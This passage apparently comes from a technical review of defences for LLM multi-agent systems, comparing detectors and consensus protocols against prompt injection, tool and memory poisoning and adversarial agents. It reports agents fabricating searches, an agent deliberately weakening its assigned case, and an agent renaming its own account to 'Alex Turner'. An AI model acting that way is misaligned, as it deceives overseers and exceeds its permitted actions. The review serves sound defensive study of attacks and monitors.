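Shi and colleagues tested groups of eight agents, with three attacks in each group. They connected the agents in a chain, tree, star or random arrangement, and used GPT-4o-mini as the default model. The agents gave a first answer and then exchanged messages for three more rounds. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the four arrangements. XG-Guard, the strongest competing detector overall, looks for abnormal agents by examining whole sentences and individual tokens in their responses.

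| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.26% | 9.06% | 8.49% |
| Tool attack | 54.06% | 17.51% | 9.62% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.16% | 38.99% | 3.36% |
| Altered messages between agents | 13.99% | 0.46% | 0.00% |
| Average | 34.62% | 16.51% | 5.37% |

Average task accuracy was 63.78% without a defence, 80.13% with XG-Guard and 89.83% with SAIGuard. The attack success rate was also lower with SAIGuard than with competing defences in groups of 20, 50 and 80 agents.

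About 80% of SAIGuard's average advantage over XG-Guard in reducing attack success comes from memory poisoning. The two performed almost equally against prompt injection, where an older detector, G-Safeguard, did better than SAIGuard in the star and random arrangements.

Some of SAIGuard's advantage probably comes from its remedy rather than better detection. XG-Guard and the other competitors look for compromised agents after they have produced an answer, and then isolate them. SAIGuard acts earlier, and in these tests it replaced the malicious prompts it detected with benign ones, so an agent that would have been compromised could still answer correctly. This can raise its score because Shi and colleagues count a group as correct if at least half of its agents are correct. If isolated agents still count toward the group's size, as the formula implies, a group that has lost three agents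 needs four correct answers from the other five. In a real system, there may be no benign prompt to substitute.

A separate test on PoisonRAG, a dataset of poisoned documents, measured detection directly. SAIGuard's recall was 99.01%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that really were corrupted, was 98.36%. Together these give an F1 score of 98.68%, where

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
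```

When Shi and colleagues removed the graph simulation, F1 fell to 95.95%, the largest drop from removing any one part of the method. Because F1 stayed that high, most of the detection on this dataset didn't depend on the simulation. Replacing the median-based threshold with a Gaussian one reduced F1 to 97.87%.

If three in eight of the tested messages were corrupted, as the design suggests, the false-alarm rate was about 1%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 50% if only one message in a hundred were corrupted. Shi and colleagues don't report how SAIGuard affects task accuracy when there is no attack, or any test against an attacker who knows how it works.

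### Comparing each agent with the group

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, compare each agent with the rest of its group instead of with its own reconstruction. They turn each agent's response into an embedding x_i and combine it with the average embedding of the agent's neighbours and the average for the whole group. A small neural network converts these three lists of numbers into one vector, z_i. The agent's score is

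```
s_i = −(1/N) Σ_j cos(z_i, z_j)
```

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. An agent that resembles few of the others gets a high score.

To train the network without examples of attacks, Miao and colleagues create artificial ones. They take the embeddings from a clean run, choose some agents at random and add noise to their embeddings:

```
x̃_i = x_i + 0.8 ‖x_i‖ u_i
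```

Here u_i is a unit vector in a random direction, so the noise is 80% as long as the original embedding. The network learns to place the normal agents close together and the altered ones away from them.

This training sometimes adds little. When Miao and colleagues calculated the scores directly from the original embeddings, without the trained network, the AUC for one type of memory attack fell by only 0.9 to 4.9 percentage points. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. For prompt injection, training raised the AUC in three of the four arrangements but slightly lowered it in the random one.

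Like the comparison of several estimators, BlindGuard's comparison relies on an honest majority. Suppose five honest agents have identical vectors, three corrupted agents have identical vectors, and the similarity between the two groups is 0.2. An honest agent's average similarity is (5 + 3 × 0.2)/8 = 0.70 and a corrupted agent's is (3 + 5 × 0.2)/8 = 0.50, so the corrupted agents get higher scores. If five agents are corrupted and three are honest, the honest agents get higher scores and BlindGuard flags them instead.

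### What examples of attacks add

G-Safeguard is a useful comparison because it trains a graph neural network on runs where the compromised agents are labelled. Miao and colleagues tested both methods on the same embeddings. The table gives the AUC for each method, averaged over a chain, a tree, a star and a random network.

| Attack and dataset | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense (CSQA) | 78.9% | 99.7% |
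| Prompt injection, general knowledge (MMLU) | 85.2% | 98.9% |
| Prompt injection, mathematics (GSM8K) | 68.7% | 98.7% |
| Tool attack (InjecAgent) | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| Memory attack (PoisonRAG) | 82.7% | 99.7% |
| Memory attack (CSQA) | 74.7% | 95.1% |
| Memory attack (CSQA), after training on prompt injection | 76.4% | 61.1% |

G-Safeguard's results show that the embeddings contain enough information to find nearly all the compromised agents. BlindGuard finds fewer because it has no labelled examples to show which differences indicate an attack and which are harmless. But labelled examples help much less when the attack differs from those in training. After training on prompt injection, G-Safeguard was only slightly better than guessing at finding agents with poisoned memories. It had probably learned to recognise one kind of attack rather than false content in general.

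Mathematics was the hardest subject for BlindGuard, perhaps because a wrong number hardly moves an answer's embedding.

Unusual text is an uncertain sign of corruption, as BlindGuard's errors on one question show. The question asked for the probability that a student would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard missed some malicious agents because they stayed on the subject and raised plausible doubts, such as the claim that substitute teachers often still collect homework. It also flagged some honest agents because they formatted their calculations unusually or made an extra assumption.

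In most of these tests, BlindGuard flagged the three agents with the highest scores because Miao and colleagues always compromised exactly three. A real operator wouldn't know how many agents were compromised, and the same rule would isolate three even when nobody had attacked the system. On clean questions, isolating three agents hardly affected accuracy, which stayed between 88.3% and 90.0% in one set and at 100% in the other. But every agent in these groups could answer the question on its own, whereas isolating the retriever in the contract pipeline would leave the analyst with nothing to read.

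Miao and colleagues also tried flagging every agent whose score exceeded a fixed threshold. This worked about as well as the top-three rule in most cases, but worse against memory attacks in the star and random arrangements. In the star arrangement, the attack success rate was 15.67% with the threshold and 9.33% with the top-three rule.

The final harm also depends on how easily the agents accept false messages. In a random network of agents running the smaller model Qwen3-8B, prompt injection succeeded 75.3% of the time without a defence and 46.0% with BlindGuard. With GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 42.0% and 30.0%. Miao and colleagues report that the detector's AUC was similar for both models, so attacks succeeded more often with Qwen3-8B mainly because its agents were weaker.

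### The same detectors in two papers

*BlindGuard* and *SAIGuard* both report results for BlindGuard and G-Safeguard with GPT-4o-mini, on the same four arrangements and two of the same datasets. The two papers' attack success rates, averaged over the arrangements, are very different.

| Attack and defence | In *BlindGuard* | In *SAIGuard* |
|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning (PoisonRAG), no defence | 22.8% | 51.2% |
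| Memory poisoning, BlindGuard | 8.4% | 39.8% |
| Memory poisoning, G-Safeguard | 3.9% | 39.7% |
| Tool attack (InjecAgent), no defence | 44.1% | 54.1% |
| Tool attack, BlindGuard | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| Tool attack, G-Safeguard | 6.8% | 18.1% |

G-Safeguard prevents more than four-fifths of the memory attacks that would otherwise succeed in *BlindGuard*, but less than a quarter in *SAIGuard*. Differences in the attack prompts, the number of rounds or the training data could explain this, but the papers don't provide a direct comparison. The gap matters because most of SAIGuard's advantage comes from memory poisoning. Its 3.36% attack success rate there is similar to the 3.9% that *BlindGuard* reports for G-Safeguard, though against an attack that succeeded less often without a defence. I would therefore treat SAIGuard's lead as provisional until another group repeats the comparison.

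### Following a conversation over time

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) includes time in the graph because an error can take several rounds to spread. Each node represents one agent in one round and holds an embedding of that agent's response. Each edge carries a message from one round to the next. A graph neural network summarises each round, and a second network combines the rounds so far. Two decoders then reconstruct the current responses and the connections between agents. GUARDIAN uses both reconstruction errors to score each agent and removes the agent with the highest score before the next round.

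GUARDIAN keeps training on the conversation it is monitoring, excluding the agents it has already removed, so it can adapt to a new task and doesn't need a separate collection of clean runs. However, if a false claim has spread to most of the agents, GUARDIAN may learn to treat the claim as normal.

In one test, four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent after the first round and a hallucinating one after the second, and the remaining two agreed on the correct answer. Across four datasets with GPT-3.5-turbo, its detection rate ranged from 66.92% to 94.74%. This rate is a weighted average of scores from each round, not recall. A round scores 1 if the agent GUARDIAN picks is anomalous and 0 if it isn't, and early rounds count for more. When one of four agents is malicious, a random choice in the first round would be right 25% of the time.

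In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GUARDIAN was only slightly more accurate than DyLAN, which selects the most useful agents during the discussion and has no special defence against attacks. With one malicious agent and GPT-4o, accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 70.2% in an ordinary debate, 80.1% with DyLAN and 81.5% with GUARDIAN. The Challenger and Inspector methods, which helped in Huang and colleagues' experiments, reduced accuracy here to 45.2% and 38.6%.

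Using the conversation's history didn't always make GUARDIAN more accurate. Zhou and colleagues compared the full version with a simpler one that uses only the current round. On mathematics problems with GPT-3.5-turbo, the full version was more accurate with three or four agents, but the simpler one was more accurate with six or seven. With seven agents, the full version scored 45.5% and the simpler one scored 53.2%.

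### Predicting an agent's next step

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, uses a residual closer to the one in the water tank. The monitor predicts the telemetry of an agent's next step and compares it with the actual telemetry, which includes a simple embedding of the agent's output, records of its actions, and the model's uncertainty about its tokens.

The predictions come from echo-state networks, which have fixed random internal connections that act as a memory of earlier steps. If x_t is the telemetry at step t and h_t is the network's internal state, then

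```
h_t     = (1 − a) h_{t−1} + a tanh(W h_{t−1} + V x_t)
x̂_{t+1} = A [h_t ; x_t ; 1]
```

The number a controls how quickly the memory changes, and W and V stay at their initial random values. Only A is fitted, using healthy runs, which takes 1.7 seconds. The monitor scales the prediction errors by their usual size and applies a CUSUM test separately to those for the embedding, the uncertainty and the actions. It raises an alarm if any of the three totals exceeds a threshold. Dubey sets this threshold from the highest total in each healthy run, which limits the share of healthy runs with a false alarm.

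Predicting each step avoids the main weakness of a reconstruction error, because the current step can't influence its own prediction. The monitor can still gradually adapt to a fault, as the observer adapts to a faulty sensor, because each step influences later predictions.

The main results for the monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* are a recall of 0.71 with a 5% false-alarm budget and an AUC of 0.872. The paper's online abstract attributes these results to 2,823 recorded runs of real agents, but the full text attributes them to a simulator. The simulator generates telemetry without running a language model, so Dubey built the signs of each failure into the data. The results show that the monitor can find such signs, but not how often real failures produce them.

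### Ordinary failures and corrupted content

The 2,823 real runs cover three agent frameworks, three local models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor's recall on these runs depended heavily on the type of failure. The table gives the range of recall for each type across the datasets that contain it.

| Failure | Recall |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats the same actions | 48–100% |
| Series of tool errors | 17–100% |
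| Sudden change of goal | 66–86% on four of five datasets |
| Tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

As expected from telemetry, the monitor detects an agent's strange behavior much better than it detects that the agent has received false information.

Dubey therefore added nine measurements of content, including whether a tool's result is relevant to the query and whether its data have a valid format. In the best configuration, recall rose from 27% to 58% for corrupted content and from 74% to 79% for behavioural failures. The new measurements can detect an irrelevant document or a broken file, but not a wrong number in the right format. Dubey concludes that telemetry can't reveal this kind of error without an external reference.

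Dubey compared the echo-state networks with a simpler detector that has no memory of earlier steps. The networks' recall was 40 percentage points higher when at least nine steps followed the start of a failure, but only 9 points higher when three or fewer did. In the contract pipeline, only two or three messages follow an error by the retriever, so evidence would have little time to build up.

The monitor also needs to be recalibrated on new healthy runs for each deployment. When it was calibrated on one model, Qwen2.5, and tested on another, Llama 3.1, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama 3.1 raised the AUROC to 0.885. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group, its AUROC was 0.745, but with false alarms limited to 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would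 catch. Failed runs tended to score higher than healthy ones, but rarely higher than the most unusual healthy runs.

### When an exact check is available

In some of Dubey's tasks, the agent had to report a total based on figures from its tools. A program can recompute that total, so the residual is the difference between the reported and recomputed totals. This check caught 60% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% of the same failures and raised false alarms in 17% of the healthy runs. Adding a second check, that the agent had made every required tool call, raised the share of failures caught to 96%.

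Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, so he tested them again, unchanged, on 120 new runs. They caught 93% of the failures, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. With only 64 healthy runs, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. The checks also don't show whether the tools' figures were correct, so they can miss a wrong price that the agent adds up correctly.

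The checks can also help to repair a run. Dubey returned each failed run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and let it continue. Retrying without advice corrected 16% of the failures. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right answer, corrected 45% and raised the success rate across all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. But when a tool was broken, retrying retrieved the same bad result.

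## Can the system tell which component is at fault?

Retrying helps only if the system finds and retries the component where the error began, which is often not where the error became visible. In the contract pipeline, for example, a wrong figure from an outdated contract may become visible only in the writer's report, after every component has repeated it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured how far the source of a failure usually is from the point where the failure becomes visible. They looked through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems for the earliest error in each whose consequences reached the final failure. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the error to the visible failure was 67% of the run. Wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information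 accounted for 42% of the errors, and fabrications, such as reporting a search that never took place, for 26%.

The visible failure is also a poor guide to the kind of error that caused it. In 44 of the runs, an agent checked some work and wrongly approved it. The original errors were 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs between agents, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. The checker caused none of these errors, though a better one might have caught some of them.

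Claude, a language model, made these annotations from written instructions, and Wang and colleagues have not yet measured how closely its annotations match those of human annotators. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

### How often a model finds the faulty step

The simplest way to find the source is to give a language model the record of a failed run and ask it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When benchmark to test this. It contains records of failed runs, with human labels for the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual scores. If e is the labelled step and ê is the step the method chooses, then

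```
step accuracy  = P(ê = e)
agent accuracy = P(the agent acting at ê = the agent acting at e)
```

The best method in the 2025 study named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because one agent usually acts many times in a run. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of one set of runs but the right step in only 6.9%.

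Newer methods are considerably better at locating the faulty component. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards along the dependencies between steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, a filter that removes irrelevant details from the record before another method, such as CORRECT, looks for the source of the failure.

| Method | Runs | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
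|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in the 2025 study | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| FALAT | Teams assembled by a program | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| FALAT | A system designed by hand | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | Two subsets combined | 72.3% | 50.0% |

Magentic-One, the system designed by hand, has a median of about 32 steps per run in Who&When, compared with 10 for the assembled teams, so there are more steps to choose from. The papers may also use different models and settings, so the table is not a ranking of FALAT against DuoTrace.

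Part of any method's step accuracy may come from guessing. If the labelled mistake is the first step in 20% of runs, a program that always answers "the first step" would score 20% without reading anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore reports how much a method gains over a baseline that uses only the step's position.

Some labels may also identify the wrong kind of cause. Wang and colleagues searched the text of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When and found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25, so a method could score well on these runs without detecting what ended them.

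Even without such crashes, a failure may not come from just one step. The origin that Wang and colleagues identified matched the labelled step in 40 of 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. Some of this disagreement arises because the label marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, rather than the first error. But 34 of their 95 runs contained a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure, so a method can be marked wrong even when it names a real fault.

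### Weighting answers by confidence

Agents can also compare their answers during the run and ignore those that seem unreliable. Researchers often describe this as a problem of Byzantine faults, in which a component may fail in any way, including by sending different messages to different neighbours.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, CP-WBFT, that appears to tolerate far more Byzantine agents than the classical limit of fewer than a third. The protocol gives each agent's answer a confidence score. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident, and the group then selects the answer with the highest average confidence among its supporters. In one example, six agents answer 18 with a confidence of 0.005 and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656, and the group chooses 6, which is correct.

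In one version of the protocol, each agent states its own confidence. In the other, a small classifier estimates it from the model's internal activations. The second version chose the right answer to every question in the test, even though six of the seven agents were "malicious".

These agents were weaker models that gave more wrong answers, but they did not try to deceive the group about their confidence, so they were not Byzantine in the classical sense. A Byzantine agent could claim a confidence of 1 for any answer. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions for each task, which they chose because the stronger model did well on them and the weaker one did badly. The version with stated confidence did much worse on safety questions, where the group chose correctly only 20% to 40% of the time.

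The connections between agents affected how many of them ended with the right answer. On mathematics questions, with confidence taken from activations, all seven agents were right when every agent could communicate with every other, compared with 43% in a chain and 29% in a star with a malicious agent at the centre.

### Self-Anchored Consensus

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* proposes a protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), that does not rely on the sender's confidence. Each agent uses its own model to score every answer it receives, as well as its own answer, from 0 to 1. Let s_ij be the score that agent i gives to agent j's answer, and let F be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any agent should have to withstand. In each round, agent i calculates

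```
below_i = neighbours j with s_ij < s_ii
keep_i  = all neighbours except the F lowest-scoring members of below_i
```

If below_i has F or fewer members, the agent discards them all. It then revises its answer using those it kept and scores the result.

Suppose F is 1, and an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Two of the neighbours' answers score below 0.7, but the agent discards only the one that scored 0.2. The rule comes from numerical consensus methods in which nodes discard the most extreme values they receive.

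Discarding messages can split the network. In a ring of four agents where each may ignore one neighbour, agents 1 and 2 can ignore 4 and 3 respectively, while 3 and 4 ignore 2 and 1. The ring then becomes two pairs that get no information from each other. To prevent this, SAC requires the graph to be (F + 1)-robust. A graph is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Each agent can then lose up to F incoming channels, and information from at least one agent can still reach all the others.

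Seven fully connected agents meet this condition for F = 3. The smaller of any two separate groups has at most three members, so each member has at least four neighbours outside the group. Sparser graphs can also meet the condition, and they require fewer messages.

The protocol's other guarantee is that every answer a reliable agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score that agent gives to any reliable agent's answer. This doesn't guarantee that the kept answers are correct. An agent that finds a wrong answer convincing can keep it and discard a correct one while still meeting the condition.

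The tests connected seven agents in three different graphs. On the first two tasks in the table, four agents used a strong model, two used a weaker one and one was adversarial. On the third, a mathematics competition, four agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and three were adversarial. The last two columns give the accuracy of a majority vote among the honest agents after six rounds.

| Task | Strong agents before discussion | CP-WBFT | SAC |
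|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 77–81% | 38–49% | 78–79% |
| 30 common-sense questions | 83–85% | 17–27% | 77–83% |
| HMMT-25 competition | 100% | 10% | 93% |

SAC prevented most of the damage that CP-WBFT allowed, but discussion was of little use to the strong agents here, and those with GPT-5.6 Sol would have done better without it. In another mathematics test, with smaller open models, SAC raised the strong agents' accuracy from 68% to 71–72%.

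The adversarial agents in the first two tests replayed a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence in them. This attack exploits CP-WBFT's main weakness, whereas SAC ignores claimed confidence. No adversary in the tests wrote persuasive arguments to raise the scores other agents gave it. SAC also needs many language model calls: n(1 + 2T) for n agents and T rounds, or 91 for seven agents and six rounds.

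### When honest agents share an error

SAC uses the same model to answer a question and to score the answers, so a misunderstanding can affect both. Suppose six agents, all connected to one another, must work out when the ninety days' notice begins. Five wrongly count from the day the company sends the notice, and the sixth correctly counts from the end of the quarter. With F = 1, each of the five is likely to give the sixth agent's answer the lowest score and discard it. The sixth agent then receives five matching answers that contradict its own, and may change its answer.

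The protocol fails in this example because five agents made the same mistake, even though there is no adversary and the graph is well connected. Similarly, two matching errors made the fault signatures point to the wrong estimator. Language models often choose the same wrong answer, so adding more agents of the same kind may only make the wrong majority larger.

### Tracing influence backwards

*Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks at how much each agent contributed to the group's decision. It treats each agent in each round as a separate node, C_i. A language model outside the group compares every message with the recipient's next answer and gives the connection a value, g_ij, of 1 if the message supported that answer, −1 if it contradicted the answer, and 0 if it had little effect.

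The calculation starts in the last round. An agent scores 1 if its answer matches the group's final decision and −1 if it does not. Earlier scores follow from

```
Score(C_i) = (1/k_i) Σ_j g_ij × Score(C_j)
```

where k_i is the number of recipients. An agent's total score is its average over all rounds. The method flags an agent if its total differs from the other agents' totals by at least 1.5 on average, and then cuts off the messages it sends.

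A small example shows what these scores detect. Three honest agents answer "ninety", an attacker answers "thirty", and every agent sends its answer to all the others. If the attack fails, the honest agents keep their answer in the second and last round. If it succeeds, they all switch to "thirty", which becomes the final decision.

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent, first round | 1 | −1 |
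| Honest agent, last round | 1 | 1 |
| Honest agent, total | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker, first round | −1 | 1 |
| Attacker, last round | −1 | 1 |
| Attacker, total | −1 | 1 |
| Attacker's average difference from the others | 2 | 1 |

The method flags the attacker only when the attack has failed. Wu and colleagues expect a successful attacker to stand out too, because its score should be unusually high. In this example, its score is higher than the other agents' scores but doesn't reach the threshold. A longer discussion could widen the gap, but honest agents that change their answers always end with a score of 1, which narrows it.

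The score also can't distinguish an unsuccessful attacker from an honest agent that is right when everyone else is wrong. If only one agent finds the side letter that sets a 180-day notice period, the others may reject its answer. That agent's total is then −1, and the method cuts it off.

In a test with GPT-4o, five agents discussed questions from five subjects while one of them, an attacker, argued for a wrong answer. The attack lowered the group's accuracy from 89% to 76%, and the defence raised it to 86%. The method identified the attacker 91% of the time, compared with 87% for G-Safeguard, the detector trained on labelled attacks. In a second arrangement, with two more agents reviewing the answers, the figures were 93% and 89%. The group still answered most questions correctly during the attack, so many of the attacks probably failed, and the method detects failed attacks most easily.

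### Following an attack to its source

Agreement is only an indirect sign that one message influenced another. *PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead reconstructs how harmful content spread, using the messages, memory and tool results that each agent received.

PropGuard also has a node for each agent in each round. First, a small graph neural network scores the agents' responses and selects the most suspicious ones as starting points. From each starting point, a language model called the inspector repeatedly adds a neighbouring node to the suspected attack path or stops. Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks whose true spread they knew, with a reward for finding the affected nodes and a penalty for each node it added.

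Next, PropGuard judges whether each node on the path is harmful and whether the harm came from a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. It treats a harmful node as a source if no other harmful node leads into it. It repairs each source, for example by cleaning its memory or running a tool again, and then reruns the later steps that depended on it.

If PropGuard traced a forged contract through the pipeline, it should find that the writer, checker and analyst each received harmful input, and that the retriever's harmful input came from its document tool. But if it classified the retriever's passage as harmless, the analyst would appear to be the source. PropGuard would then prompt the analyst for a new answer based on the same forged passage.

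Yan and colleagues compared PropGuard with seven other defences. The table gives the attack success rates for agents in a chain.

| Attack | No defence | Best other defence | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, common sense | 52.0% | 26.7% | 16.0% |
| Prompt injection, general knowledge | 40.7% | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| Prompt injection, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| Tool attack | 44.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
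| Memory attack | 29.3% | 10.3% | 6.7% |

A different defence came second in almost every row, so PropGuard's consistency is as notable as its lead. However, the attack success rate depends on both the diagnosis and the repair, so it does not measure how often PropGuard found the true source. Even if the diagnosis missed the source, a repair could stop the attack by removing the harmful content from a later agent.

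### Testing each component with altered inputs

Comparing agents and tracing their messages both rely on a single run. Developers can learn more by changing the input and watching how each component responds. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) does this by using metamorphic relations on every component in a pipeline.

SETA is a general method and has been tested on a system that inspects railways with several neural networks. If SETA adds artificial fog to an image, for example, the network that finds objects should still find the same ones in nearly the same places, and the system should still call the same later components. In the contract pipeline, a similar test could change the supplier's name throughout the contract. The retriever should still return the same clause, and the analyst should still answer "ninety".

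Blaming the first component that breaks a relation can be misleading, because the relations never cover everything a component should do. An earlier component may have made a small error that none of its tests detects, and passed it on. SETA therefore runs many tests and calculates a failure contribution for each component:

```
FC_i = (failed tests in which component i breaks a relation)
       / (all failed tests)
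```

A test fails if any component breaks a relation. Each component's score is the share of failed tests in which it breaks one. This score measures association rather than cause, so it can be highest for the wrong component. Suppose 100 tests fail. The network that finds objects breaks a relation in 60 of them, and the network that classifies those objects breaks one in the same 60 and in 30 others. The classifier has the higher score, 0.9 against 0.6, although two-thirds of its failures came after an error by the other network. Developers could repeat the tests with the correct objects as the classifier's input to find out which failures are its own.

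SETA is most useful before a system is deployed, since it shows which components are fragile over many inputs. It is less suited to explaining a single wrong report from a deployed system, because the error may have a cause that no prepared test covers.

### Asking the agents themselves

Developers can also question the agents after a failure. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026) tested whether the agents that carried out a task can identify which of them failed.

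A language model first lists every component that could be responsible, including hardware and people. Each agent then reviews its own work and what it saw the other agents do, and writes a report. In the full protocol, the agents read one another's reports and ask each other questions. Finally, each agent votes privately for the component or components it considers responsible, and POIROT adds up the votes.

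Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared this with a single language model that reads the whole record. They used 121 cases from Who&When and a new benchmark, BLAME, which contains two systems with deliberately inserted faults. One, RehabTeam, plans robot-assisted walking therapy for children and has seven possible sources of failure. The other, TradingAgents, is a group of twelve financial agents with fifteen possible sources of failure. An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right components. The table gives the accuracy for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

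| Method | Who&When | RehabTeam | TradingAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model reads the record | 30.6% | 17.3% | 53.9% |
| Agents write reports and vote independently | 55.4% | 63.3% | 85.3% |
| Agents read all the reports, then vote | 57.9% | 58.0% | 36.3% |
| Agents also question one another, then vote | 57.9% | 42.0% | 66.7% |

The benefit came from independent reports rather than discussion. In TradingAgents, a data feed contained financial results dated later than the simulated day, a real anomaly unrelated to the inserted fault. Many agents mentioned it in their reports. After reading these reports, agents often kept their original suspect but also named the analyst who used the feed, who then received at least as many votes as the true culprit. All the agents cast the same vote in 55% of cases, compared with none when they voted independently. Questioning one another broke up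 this false agreement but made individual votes less accurate.

Independent voting was more accurate than the single model for all three language models on all three sets of cases, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of the nine comparisons. But these comparisons favour POIROT in one respect, because it receives the number of components at fault in advance and always names that many. The single model has to determine how many to name, and gets no credit if it names the faulty component but adds another. An operator investigating a real failure would not know the number either.

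Some of the single model's errors were typical of judging by the visible failure. In RehabTeam, the diagnosing doctor acts first, and it had a fault in 60 of the trials for each language model. The single model found the exact set of faults in at most 2 of these 60, and usually blamed a later component or reported no fault. The full POIROT protocol did better, but still found the exact set in only 15.

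Both methods failed on a subtler fault. In TradingAgents, one agent has to argue in favour of an investment. When this agent appeared to do its job but deliberately weakened its own case, POIROT's full protocol identified the agent in only 3 of 51 runs.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether POIROT's advantage on Who&When depends on difficulty. They expressed the advantage as an odds ratio. A method that is right with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so the full protocol's odds were about 1.38 and the single model's 0.44, a ratio of about 3.1. They divided the cases into four groups of increasing difficulty, measured by the number of tokens the model used for reasoning.

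A statistical model then estimated that the odds ratio changes by a factor of 0.87 from one group to the next harder one, where 1 would mean no change. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 1.41, so the advantage might shrink or grow as cases become harder. The p-value was 0.57, meaning that if difficulty made no difference, 57% of repeated experiments would give an estimate at least this far from 1 by chance.

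Independent voting used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the single model on the two BLAME systems. The full protocol used about 80 to 110 times as many on TradingAgents and gave a less accurate answer.

### Removing, cutting or replacing

After isolating a fault, the system has to respond in a way that stops the harm without losing too much useful work.

| Response | Difficulty if the diagnosis is right | Result if the diagnosis is wrong |
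|---|---|---|
| Remove the component | Its useful work also stops | The system loses a healthy component and keeps the faulty one |
| Cut a channel | The recipient loses correct messages too, and may already have stored the false one | The recipient loses a good source |
| Replace one message | The sender may make the same error again | The system wastes a call, and the error remains |
| Repair the source and rerun later steps | Every step that used the false content has to run again | The later steps run again with the same false content |

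Removing an agent works best in a group where all the agents can do the same task. In the contract pipeline, each component has a different job, so removing one would stop the pipeline, as would cutting the channel from the retriever to the analyst. Yan and colleagues criticise earlier defences because blocking an agent also blocks its correct messages.

SAC's filter is a milder form of cutting a channel. An agent that ignores a neighbour in one round scores it again in the next, and can stop ignoring it if its answer improves. This suits a model that makes occasional mistakes, but it would also give another chance to a component that an attacker controls.

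Replacing one message preserves the most useful work, and SAIGuard does this by having the sender rewrite an altered message. Replacement requires a more precise diagnosis than removing an agent, because the system has to find the right message as well as the right agent. With the best figures above, an operator who acted on every diagnosis would remove the wrong agent in 28% of failures and look for the error at the wrong step in half of all failures. A wrong replacement usually does less damage than a wrong removal, so replacement is the safer first response when the diagnosis is uncertain and the message has not yet caused harm.

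None of these responses is enough if other components have already stored the error. In Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, an agent or tool noticed a problem in 29, or 31%. There was a response in 34 runs, including some where nothing had clearly identified a problem. None removed the whole error from the system's plans, beliefs or other stored information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief that had led to the previous one, so it soon got stuck again.

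Such responses may sometimes work. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, which excludes any in which an agent corrected the error and completed the task. But the failed runs often contained the evidence agents needed. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and agents acted on it in only seven.

Returning an agent to an earlier state can remove a false belief if the earlier state doesn't contain the cause. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. They judged this from the records, without rerunning the agents.

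Restoring an agent also doesn't undo what it has done elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring its memory would let it ask the right person, but its account would still have the wrong name. The system would need a separate record of the agent's outside actions to detect and reverse the name change.

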